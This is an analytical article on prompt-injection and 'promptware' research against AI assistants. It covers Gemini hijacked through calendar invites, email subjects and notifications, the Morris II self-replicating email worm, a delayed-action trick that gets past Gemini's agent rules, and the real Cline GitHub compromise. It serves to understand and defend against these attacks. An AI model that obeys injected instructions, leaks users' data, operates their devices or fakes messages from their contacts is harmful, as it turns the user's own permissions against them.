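# Or Yair on promptware and the security risks of AI assistants

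## Or Yair, promptware and the Morris II worm

Or Yair leads a security research team at SafeBreach, which sells software for simulating cyberattacks and so has something to gain when customers worry about new ones. In 2025 he worked with Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University and Stav Cohen of the Technion on attacks against Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini act against the calendar's owner, for example by opening the windows of their home. The researchers call such text promptware. Yair's main public claims are that giving assistants tools widens the attack surface (the places where an attacker can get in or do harm), that promptware is practical, and that vendors must change their designs as well as patch individual holes.

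Yair's earlier research was mainly on Windows components, with some work on Linux and Android, according to his speaker biography for *Win-DoS Epidemic*, a talk with Shahak Morag at the DEF CON 33 hacker conference in August 2025. The biography lists seven years in security research. One result of the Win-DoS project was Win-DDoS, an attack based on a flaw that let Yair and Morag direct domain controllers, the servers that manage log-ins on a Windows network, to flood a victim's server with traffic (The Hacker News, 2025). They said tens of thousands of publicly reachable controllers could be misused this way. The attack loosely resembles the Gemini work in that an outsider directs trusted software.

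### From language model to injected instruction

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to predict text, and it responds to whatever text it is given. An assistant is a product, such as Gemini, that lets a user ask an LLM to read data and carry out tasks. Suppose a neighbour shares a soup recipe as an online document, and a cook asks an assistant to summarise it and put the ingredients on a shopping list. The assistant needs functions, called tools, to open the document and write the list. In Gemini, a main LLM, the orchestrator, plans the job and assigns tasks to agents, which are LLM components with their own tools. The LLM's context is everything it is given when it answers, which here means the cook's request, the earlier conversation and, once the document is open, the recipe.

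Suppose the recipe ends with an instruction to write any summary in rhyme. The cook may well get a rhyming summary without having asked for one. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content that the assistant later reads for its user. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, like a customer who types instructions into a shop's chatbot to get a discount.

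Both work because an LLM receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same context, and so cannot reliably tell them apart. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The indirect kind followed in February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues planted instructions on web pages. When Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, read the pages on a user's behalf, the user's data leaked.

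### Whether the word "promptware" adds anything

Nassi and colleagues define promptware as prompts "engineered to behave like malware". The prompt can be text, an image or a sound recording, and it acts on the LLM while the LLM is answering, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with its training. On their project website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair distinguish promptware from injection and jailbreaks. Injection gives the attacker access. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, which increases what an attacker with access can do. Promptware is the whole malicious program, which may use both.

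The rhyming recipe is therefore an injection but not promptware, because it does no harm. A recipe that made the assistant send the cook's address book to a stranger would be promptware. It might not need a jailbreak, since assistants routinely send mail on request. Brodt and colleagues say that injection alone may be enough when the model would ordinarily perform the action.

Nassi and colleagues use "promptware" more loosely than its definition suggests. In their survey of earlier work, they apply the term to jailbreaks that get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot and to methods for extracting a model's training data. By that standard, almost any hostile prompt qualifies. The term also predates the Gemini research. Cohen, Nassi and Ron Bitton used it in the title of a 2024 paper that Yair did not co-author.

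The fullest argument for having the word at all comes from Brodt and colleagues, a group that includes Nassi and the security writer Bruce Schneier but not Yair. They divide an attack into seven stages, on the model of the "kill chain" that analysts use for conventional intrusions:

1. initial access, through prompt injection;
2. privilege escalation, through a jailbreak;
3. reconnaissance, in which the prompt gets the LLM to reveal what data and tools it can reach;
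4. persistence, in the assistant's memory or in documents it will read again;
5. command and control, which lets the attacker send new orders;
6. lateral movement, meaning spread from the first compromised component to others, on the same device or on other people's;
7. the final harmful action.

They object that the SQL comparison encourages people to treat prompt injection as a problem of filtering input. People who expect a good enough filter to solve it have little reason to ask what an injected instruction can reach once it gets through. SQL injection usually stays inside a database, while prompt injection can extend to anything the application has permission to do.

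To show that the later stages are more than theory, they classified thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved persistence or lateral movement. Of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026, fifteen covered four or more stages, though no attack from any year covered more than five.

The trend toward more stages deserves less weight than the stages themselves. The number of attacks with four or more stages is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction, while the paper's table adds up to twenty-two. The sample is a bigger problem. It consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the rise in the number of stages partly reflects what researchers chose to build. The stages are also not always distinct. The Gemini attacks delayed an instruction until a later turn of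 the conversation, which the paper's text treats as evasion during initial access but its table lists under privilege escalation. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries are not always sharp and offers the scheme as an aid to thinking.

The uptake of the term "promptware" is so far little evidence of independent support, because Nassi is an author of the Morris II paper, the Gemini paper and the kill-chain paper. Schneier (2025) called the Gemini paper "Really good research" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, a few months before the publication of the kill-chain paper, which he co-authored. The term is useful for discussing what happens after an injection succeeds, but it doesn't help explain why injections succeed, and "prompt injection" is already adequate for describing a one-step attack.

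### Morris II

The comparison with malware is most literal at the lateral movement stage, where the main early example is a worm. A worm is malware that copies itself, spreads to new machines and does something harmful on each. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one that spreads through AI email assistants. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, the first internet worm. Yair was not involved in the research.

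The mechanism is what they call an adversarial self-replicating prompt: text that makes a model repeat the text in its answer and also carry out a harmful task. They write this as

$$G(w \,\|\, x \,\|\, y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \,\|\, x$$

where $G$ is the model, $x$ is the hostile prompt, $w$ and $y$ are whatever surrounds it, and $\|$ means "followed by". The important feature is that $x$ appears on both sides. An ordinary prompt produces an answer and is finished, but here the answer contains the prompt, so the next model to read the answer can start the process again.

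The worm depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to spread. In this common design, an assistant searches a store of old messages and adds the most relevant ones to the LLM's context. In the main experiment, the attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant stores. Later someone else writes to the recipient, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background for a reply. The LLM copies the hostile text into the reply and adds private details from the other emails in its context. The assistant of the person who receives the reply then stores it too. The worm uses only the assistant's ordinary permissions to read stored mail and write replies.

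The authors first tested the attack on fifty emails from one author's university account, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. To succeed, the attacker needed the assistant to retrieve the hostile email and the model to copy its prompt and leak data. When the assistant gave Gemini Pro between five and fifteen stored emails, the model copied the prompt and leaked data every time, but the assistant retrieved the hostile email only 5% to 10% of the time, or one new mailbox for every ten to twenty emails received. With twenty to thirty emails in context, retrieval rose to between 20% and 60%, while copying and leaking fell to between 40% and 80%. The authors put the resulting rate at one new mailbox for every two to five emails. One in two looks too high, since it would require both rates to peak together, and one falls as the other rises.

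A second version of the worm spread through an image. The researchers tested it on LLaVA, an open model they ran on their own server, with a mailbox of eight emails. The assistant could sort incoming mail and forward it without asking. LLaVA initially classed a shop's advertisement as spam, but the assistant forwarded it after the researchers made changes to the attached image that were too slight to notice. This version is much harder to carry out because the attacker needs the model itself or a close substitute to prepare the image.

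Cohen and colleagues tested the email version on a larger scale in a January 2025 revision of their paper. They took 2,000 messages belonging to twenty employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal email is a standard research dataset, and ran 3,000 drafting tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash. With twenty emails in context, the worm succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a user's draft. It succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line.

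That figure comes from favourable conditions. The hostile email opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, so it looked relevant to Enron mail. In a separate comparison, the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox and found that email 77.1% of the time, but found one with a generic greeting only 19.5% of the time. The earlier figure also counts emails rather than people, and a recipient becomes a new host only if they use an assistant that stores and reuses mail in the same way.

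The researchers then passed the hostile text through twenty mailboxes in sequence. The rate of successful copying and leaking stayed above 90% until the eleventh and had dropped to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails were in context. Results also varied by model. In a run with ten emails in context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64%. The researchers assumed that each assistant would retrieve the hostile email, so these runs measure how well the text survives repeated copying, not how fast a worm would spread.

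The researchers didn't test the worm on a commercial email assistant. They built their own assistants, mostly around commercial LLMs, using a public tutorial for the first tests, and kept everything in a laboratory to avoid releasing a worm. They argue that Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini for Workspace share the relevant features, because both take in messages from outsiders and use stored messages to help draft mail. That is a reasonable ground for concern, but the tests don't show what the success rate would be against a product whose vendor screens stored mail before the LLM sees it, because the test assistant had no such screening.

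The phrase "zero-click" in the paper's subtitle could also mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it means the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, though the application must still store, retrieve and process the message. In the revised experiments, the user also has to send the draft that the assistant produces. Someone who read the draft first would have a fair chance of noticing a block of strange instructions and a list of private details.

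The stolen data goes to the victim's own correspondents, not to the attacker, because the hostile text controls what the assistant writes but not who receives the email. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people. As a defence, they propose a filter called the Virtual Donkey, which looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

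The 2024 paper ended with a forecast that such worms "will appear in the next few years in real products", a line MediaPost quoted. Later research points in that direction but doesn't settle the question. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied spread between LLM agents, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) built a different kind of worm that uses an LLM to devise its attacks as it goes. Both studies were limited to controlled environments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the Morris II work shows such a worm is feasible but does not document one spreading through public email.

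### The worm in the Gemini paper

Nassi and colleagues present their 2025 work, on movement within a device, as the complement of Morris II, which moved off the device from one person's assistant to another's. In one demonstration, Gemini read a calendar invitation and used its permission to open other apps on an Android phone to start Zoom, which streamed video of the user to the attacker. (The abstract of their talk, also called *Invitation Is All You Need!*, labels this "inter-device" movement, which must be a slip, since the apps are all on one phone.) Spreading between people increases the number of victims from a single injection, while spreading between apps lets the attacker do more to one victim by adding each new app's permissions.

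The paper's abstract says the researchers demonstrate fourteen attack scenarios. The last is a worm, which the paper gives the highest risk rating, but they did not run it. In the email theft they did run, Gemini read an email with a hostile subject line, used its permission to open the web browser, and sent the subject of another email to a server the researchers controlled. They reason that an attacker could collect the victim's contacts in the same way and send each of them the same hostile email. The talk abstract claims more than the paper, counting fifteen exploitations and listing the launch of a worm among them.

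The reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out steps that Morris II had to carry out. The demonstrated attack stole subject lines, whereas a worm would need a supply of working email addresses. Nassi and colleagues also do not specify whether the hijacked assistant or the attacker's server would write and send the new emails. If the assistant did, the emails would come from someone the next victim knows, but Gemini would have to send them without its user stopping it. If the server did, the attack would be an automated mailing campaign using stolen address books. The LLM would not need to copy anything, and each message would come from a stranger.

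## Why access to tools widens the attack surface

Nassi and colleagues' wider argument about tools, like their untested worm, depends on what Gemini has permission to do. It has three premises, though they don't set it out formally: an assistant reads content that strangers can send, the LLM inside it does not reliably separate data from instructions, and the assistant acts with its user's permissions. If all three hold, a stranger can use text to reach whatever the user has connected to the assistant. Each new connection then gives the stranger another way to send text in or another action to trigger.

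### How well the premises hold

Email accepts messages from strangers by design, so an assistant that reads it can receive content from them too. Gemini read email subjects, invitation titles and the names of shared documents, and an outsider who knew the victim's address could supply any of these.

The risk is less certain with calendars, because Google Calendar lets people choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and note that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a boss or a spouse. In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen of Google objects that the researchers had changed the default settings. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked from an email subject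 or a document title. That doesn't answer Wen's objection about calendars, but attackers can still use email, since anyone can send one.

Sources outside the group support the claim about data and instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM has no separate way of handling instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. Developers can label the untrusted part of the text, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful practice, not a hard security boundary. Google DeepMind said more mildly in May 2025 that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate" a user's instructions from commands in the data they retrieve (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

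*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against thirteen leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound, not an estimate of what happens to ordinary users, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the criterion for success was strict in most scenarios, where an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

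Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model without extra protection and zero when Anthropic added software that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. These results are a good reason to put defences around a model, but they also show that the model itself can still be tricked.

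David C describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. By this reasoning, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. The damage therefore depends at least as much on the tools as on how clever the injected text is.

A vendor can limit the harm an attacker could do by restricting the assistant's actions. When Google connected Gemini to home devices in 2024, it said that Gemini couldn't perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras (quoted in Willison, 2024). Gemini could operate lights, climate control and window coverings.

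### Gemini's design in early 2025

At the time of the research, Gemini's orchestrator ran on a general-purpose LLM such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. It could call agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and other services. On Android, a Utilities agent could also open apps and web pages on the phone. The tools differed between the website, the phone app and Google Assistant, an older voice assistant that by then also ran on Gemini.

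Gemini's short-term memory was the current conversation. Its long-term memory carried over between conversations and held facts the user had asked it to save, along with information from the user's files, emails and meetings.

Google had anticipated part of the problem. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context was private, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent or pass it what it had read. But the calendar agent had to return an answer to the orchestrator, and that answer consisted largely of event titles. A title written by a stranger therefore entered the context of the orchestrator, which could start every other agent.

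### The five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort their scenarios into five classes, which differ mainly in whose permissions the hostile text ends up using.

| Class | What Gemini read | Permission used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Invitation title | Answering the user | Verbal abuse; promotion of a crowdfunding project |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Shared document | Saving information about the user | False information in later conversations |
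| Tool misuse | Invitation title | The calendar agent's own tools | Loss of a real event; addition of false ones |
| Automatic agent invocation | Invitation title | The Google Home agent's tools | Open windows; lights and boiler on |
| Automatic app invocation | Invitation title or email subject | Opening apps and web pages, then each app's own permissions | Location tracking, a file download, live video, theft of meeting titles and an email subject |

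Short-term context poisoning is the first step in all the other attacks, because it gets the attacker's text into the conversation. By itself, it uses only the tool the user asked for, and the harm lies in what Gemini tells the user. The paper is inconsistent about the entry point, describing calendar invitations in its body text but listing Google Docs in the summary table. It also argues that an attacker could use the same method for phishing, by having Gemini recommend a fake log-in page instead of the crowdfunding project.

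An attack on long-term memory is not limited to a single conversation. Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate one, explaining that Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, had already altered Gemini's saved information. Yair gave another reason in 2026, writing that the team's technique had failed to change long-term memory. The paper describes running experiments for eleven of the fourteen scenarios, all except the memory attack, the phishing and the worm.

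In tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text also carries out the attack. In one attack, a user asked Gemini for the week's events, and it deleted one at random. The request required only permission to read the calendar, but the calendar agent could also delete events.

The remaining classes involve lateral movement. Automatic agent invocation moves from one Gemini agent to another. Automatic app invocation moves from Gemini to other apps on the device, which the researchers call on-device lateral movement. In the Zoom attack, the Utilities agent only opened a link, and the camera access came from Zoom. The phone's browser similarly revealed the user's approximate location and sent the titles of six meetings to the researchers' server. An injection can therefore reach more than a list of Gemini's own tools would suggest.

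### From an invitation to a smart-home window

The window attack begins when someone sends the victim an invitation with a hostile title and the calendar accepts it. Later, the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. The orchestrator passes the task to the calendar agent, which reads the events and returns their titles, including the hostile one. Yair told Wired that when a user asks for the day's events, "we can add something to the [LLM's] context".

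The calendar agent has no control over the house, and Google's rules prevented it from starting an agent that did. The researchers got past this by delaying the action until a later turn of the conversation. The orchestrator then treated the instruction as the user's own and called the Google Home agent, which had permission to operate the window. The attack required no stolen password or flaw in the window's motor because it combined two permissions the user had already given Gemini, to read the calendar and to control the home.

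It is unclear whether the attack opened windows or only their shutters. Nassi and colleagues write of opening the windows and reason that a burglar could then get in. Wired reports that smart shutters rolled up over four windows in the Tel Aviv flat used for the demonstration, which would fit the "window coverings" on Google's list. Raised shutters expose a room to view, but a burglar would still have to get through the glass. Wired also reports that the researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system with physical consequences. That claim doesn't depend on whether the windows opened, since the lights and the boiler responded too.

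### Notifications and trust in contacts

Yair extended the argument in *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, a June 2026 SafeBreach post about his later research. He had reported the findings to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed a fix that November, so the post describes an older version of Gemini. On Android, the Utilities agent can read a user's notifications aloud. Yair found that instructions in a notification could take control of the conversation, which makes any app that can send notifications a possible entry point. He lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger, and calls the resulting attack surface "effectively infinite".

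Much more hostile text can arrive through these apps than through calendars. But the apps all reach Gemini through a single tool, which reads notifications, so a user or a vendor can close all these routes by switching that tool off.

Yair's more original point is that an attacker who controls what Gemini reads out can exploit the user's trust by inventing a message and attributing it to a real contact. In his example, Gemini announces a fake WhatsApp message in which the user's manager asks for research documents. In another demonstration, Yair had Gemini attribute a false message to a real sender whose name he hadn't known in advance. A driver who hears such a message can't easily check the screen.

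These fakes don't require a tool that can act on the world, because the user, who trusts both the manager and Gemini, carries out the action. Disconnecting Gemini from the windows and the boiler wouldn't prevent this. Tools that only read therefore widen the attack surface too, at least when they read private messages aloud to someone who isn't looking at the screen. Yair also writes that attackers could target millions of people this way. His demonstrations show that Gemini would deliver such a message, but not how many people would obey it.

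He also made changes that outlast a conversation, which the 2025 research had failed to do. He got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that reads the user's recent messages. The Hacker News explained that this memory belongs to the account, not the phone, so the false name follows the user to other devices. Kaspersky, which sells phone security software, suggests in its overview *Attacks on Gemini* that a message to someone's phone might plant commands in an assistant that handles their work email on another device. Yair likewise writes that the method "could" compromise a tablet, computer or smart speaker, but he did not demonstrate a harmful action on a second device. Unlike Morris II, such an attack would stay among one person's devices.

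Nassi and colleagues predicted something close to this in their 2025 paper. They warned of attacks on applications that run an LLM automatically whenever data arrives, such as Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which summarises notifications. The victim would not have to do anything. Yair's research supports the warning about notifications, but his attacks were not fully automatic, since the victim still had to ask Gemini to read the notifications and, for attacks that used other tools, answer a question as well. Attacks without any user action remain plausible, and Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection may be possible with no direct input from the user.

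The paper also predicted untargeted attacks, such as a malicious restaurant listing on Google Maps that could affect anyone who asked Gemini where to eat. Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, reports that the researchers repeated both predictions at the Black Hat security conference. Yair's notification attack doesn't test the prediction about untargeted attacks, because the attacker still has to send a message to each victim's phone.

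### How far the argument goes

Nassi and colleagues call their attacks "1/2-click" as a compromise. The victim has to ask the assistant about meetings or emails, which would ordinarily make the attack "1-click", but they argue that it is effectively "0-click" since the average user checks these several times a day. Their argument has a gap, because someone who checks in the calendar app never sets off the attack, and the paper has no figures on how often people ask Gemini instead. The voice assistant narrows this gap somewhat, as Yair notes, because Gemini opens the microphone whenever it asks a question, which draws the user into replying.

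What an attacker can do also depends on the device. Automatic app invocation and the notification route existed only on Android. An attacker could delete the calendar events of someone who used Gemini only on the web, but could not use this method to put them on a Zoom call.

Users can also disconnect tools. The Hacker News says they can close the notification route by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or by withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications. Kaspersky also suggests hiding message text in notifications so that Gemini can't read it. Nassi and colleagues recommend keeping permissions to a minimum, though they don't think vendors can rely on users to do this, because most people are not security experts. These remedies limit the danger, and they also support the argument that access to tools widens the attack surface, since removing a tool closes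 a route that was opened by adding it. However, a disconnected assistant can no longer do the things that people connected it to do.

Yair's post offers no measurement to support its rhetorical conclusion that the attack surface "expands exponentially" as assistants become more integrated, and a rough count suggests slower growth. With $n$ entry points and $m$ tools there are $n \times m$ direct routes, so five entry points and ten tools make fifty, and an eleventh tool adds five more. Doubling both numbers quadruples the routes. The number of possible tool chains grows faster, since $m$ tools allow up to $m^k$ sequences of $k$ steps, but this growth is exponential in the length of the chain, not in the number of tools. Most of these sequences would be useless to an attacker. The number of routes is also a poor measure of danger, because one connection to a front-door lock would matter more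 than twenty to music services.

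## Are promptware attacks practical?

Promptware attacks would matter less if only a few specialists could carry them out. Nassi and colleagues think much of the industry believes that attacking a machine-learning system takes expertise in adversarial machine learning (designing inputs that make models fail), a cluster of GPUs (the expensive processors that run large models), and inside access to the target. The belief has some basis, since an attacker needed the model itself or a close substitute to make the Morris II image. Nassi and colleagues say the industry was also calm because few such attacks had occurred in the wild and many academic findings had not carried over to real systems.

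The researchers counter that an attacker needs only plain English and the victim's email address. Cohen told Wired that "it's plain English that we are using", and the researchers added that almost anyone could write such a prompt. In their paper, they more cautiously put the necessary skill at the level of a computing graduate. Rehberger told Wired that the attacks might take a hacker some effort.

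The skill an attack requires depends partly on whether the attacker invents it or copies it. Someone first had to learn how Gemini passes work between its agents and find a way around the rules. Rehberger had demonstrated the delayed-action technique against Gemini in February 2024, so Nassi and colleagues started from a known method. A less skilled attacker can reuse a published prompt, but only until the vendor blocks it.

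Yair and his coauthors also believe that, as of early 2025, LLM applications were more susceptible to promptware than to attacks on memory safety. Those attacks exploit programming errors that let software read or write outside its allotted memory, which can let attackers run their own code. Yair and his coauthors give no measurements to support the comparison. It is plausible as a claim about effort, because writing an email is easier than finding a new memory flaw in a well-maintained product. It is weaker as a claim about danger, because an attacker who can run code may take over a whole device, while promptware has only the permissions of the assistant and the apps it can open.

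### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues scored their attacks with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They hoped to change opinion about LLMs the way a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee changed opinion about connected cars in 2015.

The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. For the window attack, the equipment is a laptop (3) and the expertise is that of a computing graduate (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3), must know the victim's email address (2) and needs less than a day to prepare (3). The victim only has to do something they do often, such as ask about meetings (2). The average is

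$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

The impact score is the worst of four harms: financial, operational, safety and privacy. A financial loss above $10,000, for example, is critical, and one below $100 is minor. The authors rate the window attack's safety impact as severe, because a burglar could get in, and its privacy impact as critical, because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is therefore critical. This matrix from the paper then gives the risk:

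| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to below 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to below 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
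| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The window attack is rated a critical risk. That rating is based on privacy, so it would be the same even if the attack only raised the shutters. But the harm would also require someone with a camera outside at the right moment, and none of the six factors accounts for that.

Taking one point off any factor would reduce the total from 15 to 14 and the average to 2.33, which would lower the attack's rating to "likely" and its risk to very high. User interaction is the factor most open to doubt, because a request that users make only occasionally scores 1 instead of 2. The broader judgement is less sensitive to the scores, because an attack with critical impact would have to lose eight points before its risk fell to medium.

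"Very likely" is a misleading label because the score's factors describe how easily someone could attempt an attack, not how often an attempt works or how many people would want to make one. An easy attack would still score 2.5 if nobody ever tried it. The paper's other term for the score, "practicality", is more accurate.

### The 73% figure

The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk to users. Its text rates the fourteen scenarios as follows:

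| Risk | Carried out by the researchers | Not carried out by them |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video; stealing an email subject | Worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting titles | Phishing |
| High | Verbal abuse; switching on the boiler; switching on lights; finding the user's location | None |
| Medium | Promoting a crowdfunding project; deleting or adding events; downloading a file | None |
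| Low | None | Disinformation through long-term memory |

Ten of the fourteen scenarios are rated high risk or worse, which is 71%. The paper's figure of 73% probably comes from counting video streaming twice, which would make it eleven of fifteen, because the table has separate rows for streaming by invitation and by email. The paper doesn't explain the calculation.

The three scenarios that the researchers did not run could be a larger problem, since the abstract counts them as demonstrated. Phishing is similar to the crowdfunding attack, but the victim must then enter a password or card number, so the researchers lowered its likelihood score. Without the three untested scenarios, eight of the remaining eleven are rated high or worse. That is also 73%, so the untested scenarios don't inflate the figure.

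The impact grades make more difference. Nassi and colleagues classify switching on someone's lights or boiler as a moderate safety harm, which makes each a high risk. If both were graded minor, they would be medium risks, and the share rated high or worse would fall to eight of fourteen, or 57%. Nassi and colleagues also don't always follow their own matrix. In the text, they give disinformation a minor impact and a "very likely" score, which should make it a medium risk, but they list it as low.

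The researchers also graded attacks they had designed themselves and tried only on their own accounts. This was the ethical choice, but it meant the "victim" always knew what was coming, so the tests can't show whether an ordinary user would notice a strange event title and stop. The researchers recorded videos of their attacks but gave no success rates, unlike Cohen and colleagues, who reported them for Morris II. The 73% figure is a share of a list the researchers drew up, so it doesn't measure a Gemini user's chance of being harmed.

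The eleven experiments are better evidence than the percentage. They show that people with a laptop and no inside access could make a widely used commercial assistant act against its user, which refutes the belief that such attacks need GPU clusters and privileged access.

### Google's objections

In June 2025, Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper that describes the techniques as "theoretical". The longer version of the statement says the research "demonstrated theoretical scenarios" but also credits the researchers with helping Google "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". The techniques worked in a real flat, so they are not theoretical in the ordinary sense. The word makes more sense if Google meant that nobody had used them against an unwitting victim, and Andy Wen of Google told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws. In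 April 2026, Gavish wrote for Google that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you “solve” and move on".

Wen also told Wired that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google runs both Gmail and Gemini, so it is well placed to know, but the article gives no count. His statement is compatible with the researchers' claim, since an attack can be easy to carry out and still be rare. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the security company Proofpoint, suggests that criminals might hold off on such attacks because deceiving people directly still works.

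The dispute over calendar settings is harder to resolve. The researchers replied that some attacks worked without an invitation. That is true of the video streaming and the email theft, both of which their paper rates as critical and describes as carried out by email. But the paper describes the attacks on home devices only through invitations, so the reply doesn't apply to the attack that opened the windows.

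If Wen is right that the researchers changed the default, that also undermines their argument that people tend to keep it. This tendency helps an attacker only if the default admits strangers' invitations. If the researchers had to loosen the default, the tendency would instead protect most users from strangers. Two of their other arguments don't depend on the default. Google may treat an attacker who has already been in contact with the victim as a known sender. Google also warns people who choose the "known senders" setting that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from using it.

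### Prompt injection in real attacks

The clearest real attack so far was on Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report, and that the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the break-in to a prompt injection in the title of one report.

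The attacker obtained the credential that Cline used to publish its software and, on 17 February 2026, released an altered version that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The security researcher Adnan Khan had publicly disclosed the weakness on 9 February, after Cline failed to respond to his private report.

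This strongly supports the claim that promptware attacks are practical. As in the Gemini attacks, an agent read a title written by a stranger and acted with its owner's permissions. But this agent ran automatically for a software project, without a user's request, and the injection only gave the attacker initial access. The people who downloaded the altered version were victims of a conventional attack on a software supplier.

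Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for similar attacks on GitHub by searching about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that an agent receives but people can't see on the page. They reviewed the candidates by hand and found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. Most of the others were projects' messages to their own agents. Their method would have missed the Cline attack, which used a visible title, so the true number of attacks is higher. Attacks can also do a lot of damage even if attempts are rare, since one success against Cline led to thousands of downloads.

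Of the 43 attacks, nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access credentials, and nineteen targeted projects belonging to large technology companies. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first. This took more preparation than "plain English" suggests, though the information was public. Some of the attackers may have been researchers, since six of the attacks directed data to services that security testers often use to prove an attack worked. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks succeeded after the pair removed the hidden comments.

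Most injected text on the wider web has other purposes. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses, supplemented by two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Many aimed to keep AI systems away from a site's content, expose automated visitors or promote a business. The sites' own operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections in the study's main web archive. The researchers then asked thirteen models to summarise pages containing a sample of 100 injections. Closed-source models followed the injected text in 0.6% of trials, while small open models reading plain text did so in 8%. The models had no tools to misuse, so the trials did not measure harm.

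In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own scan of the public web. It found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones that looked like experiments or pranks, and concluded that attackers were not yet using the published research at scale. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the starting number. The scan also left out most social media, and because it used a web archive, it couldn't cover private inboxes and calendars, where targeted promptware would appear.

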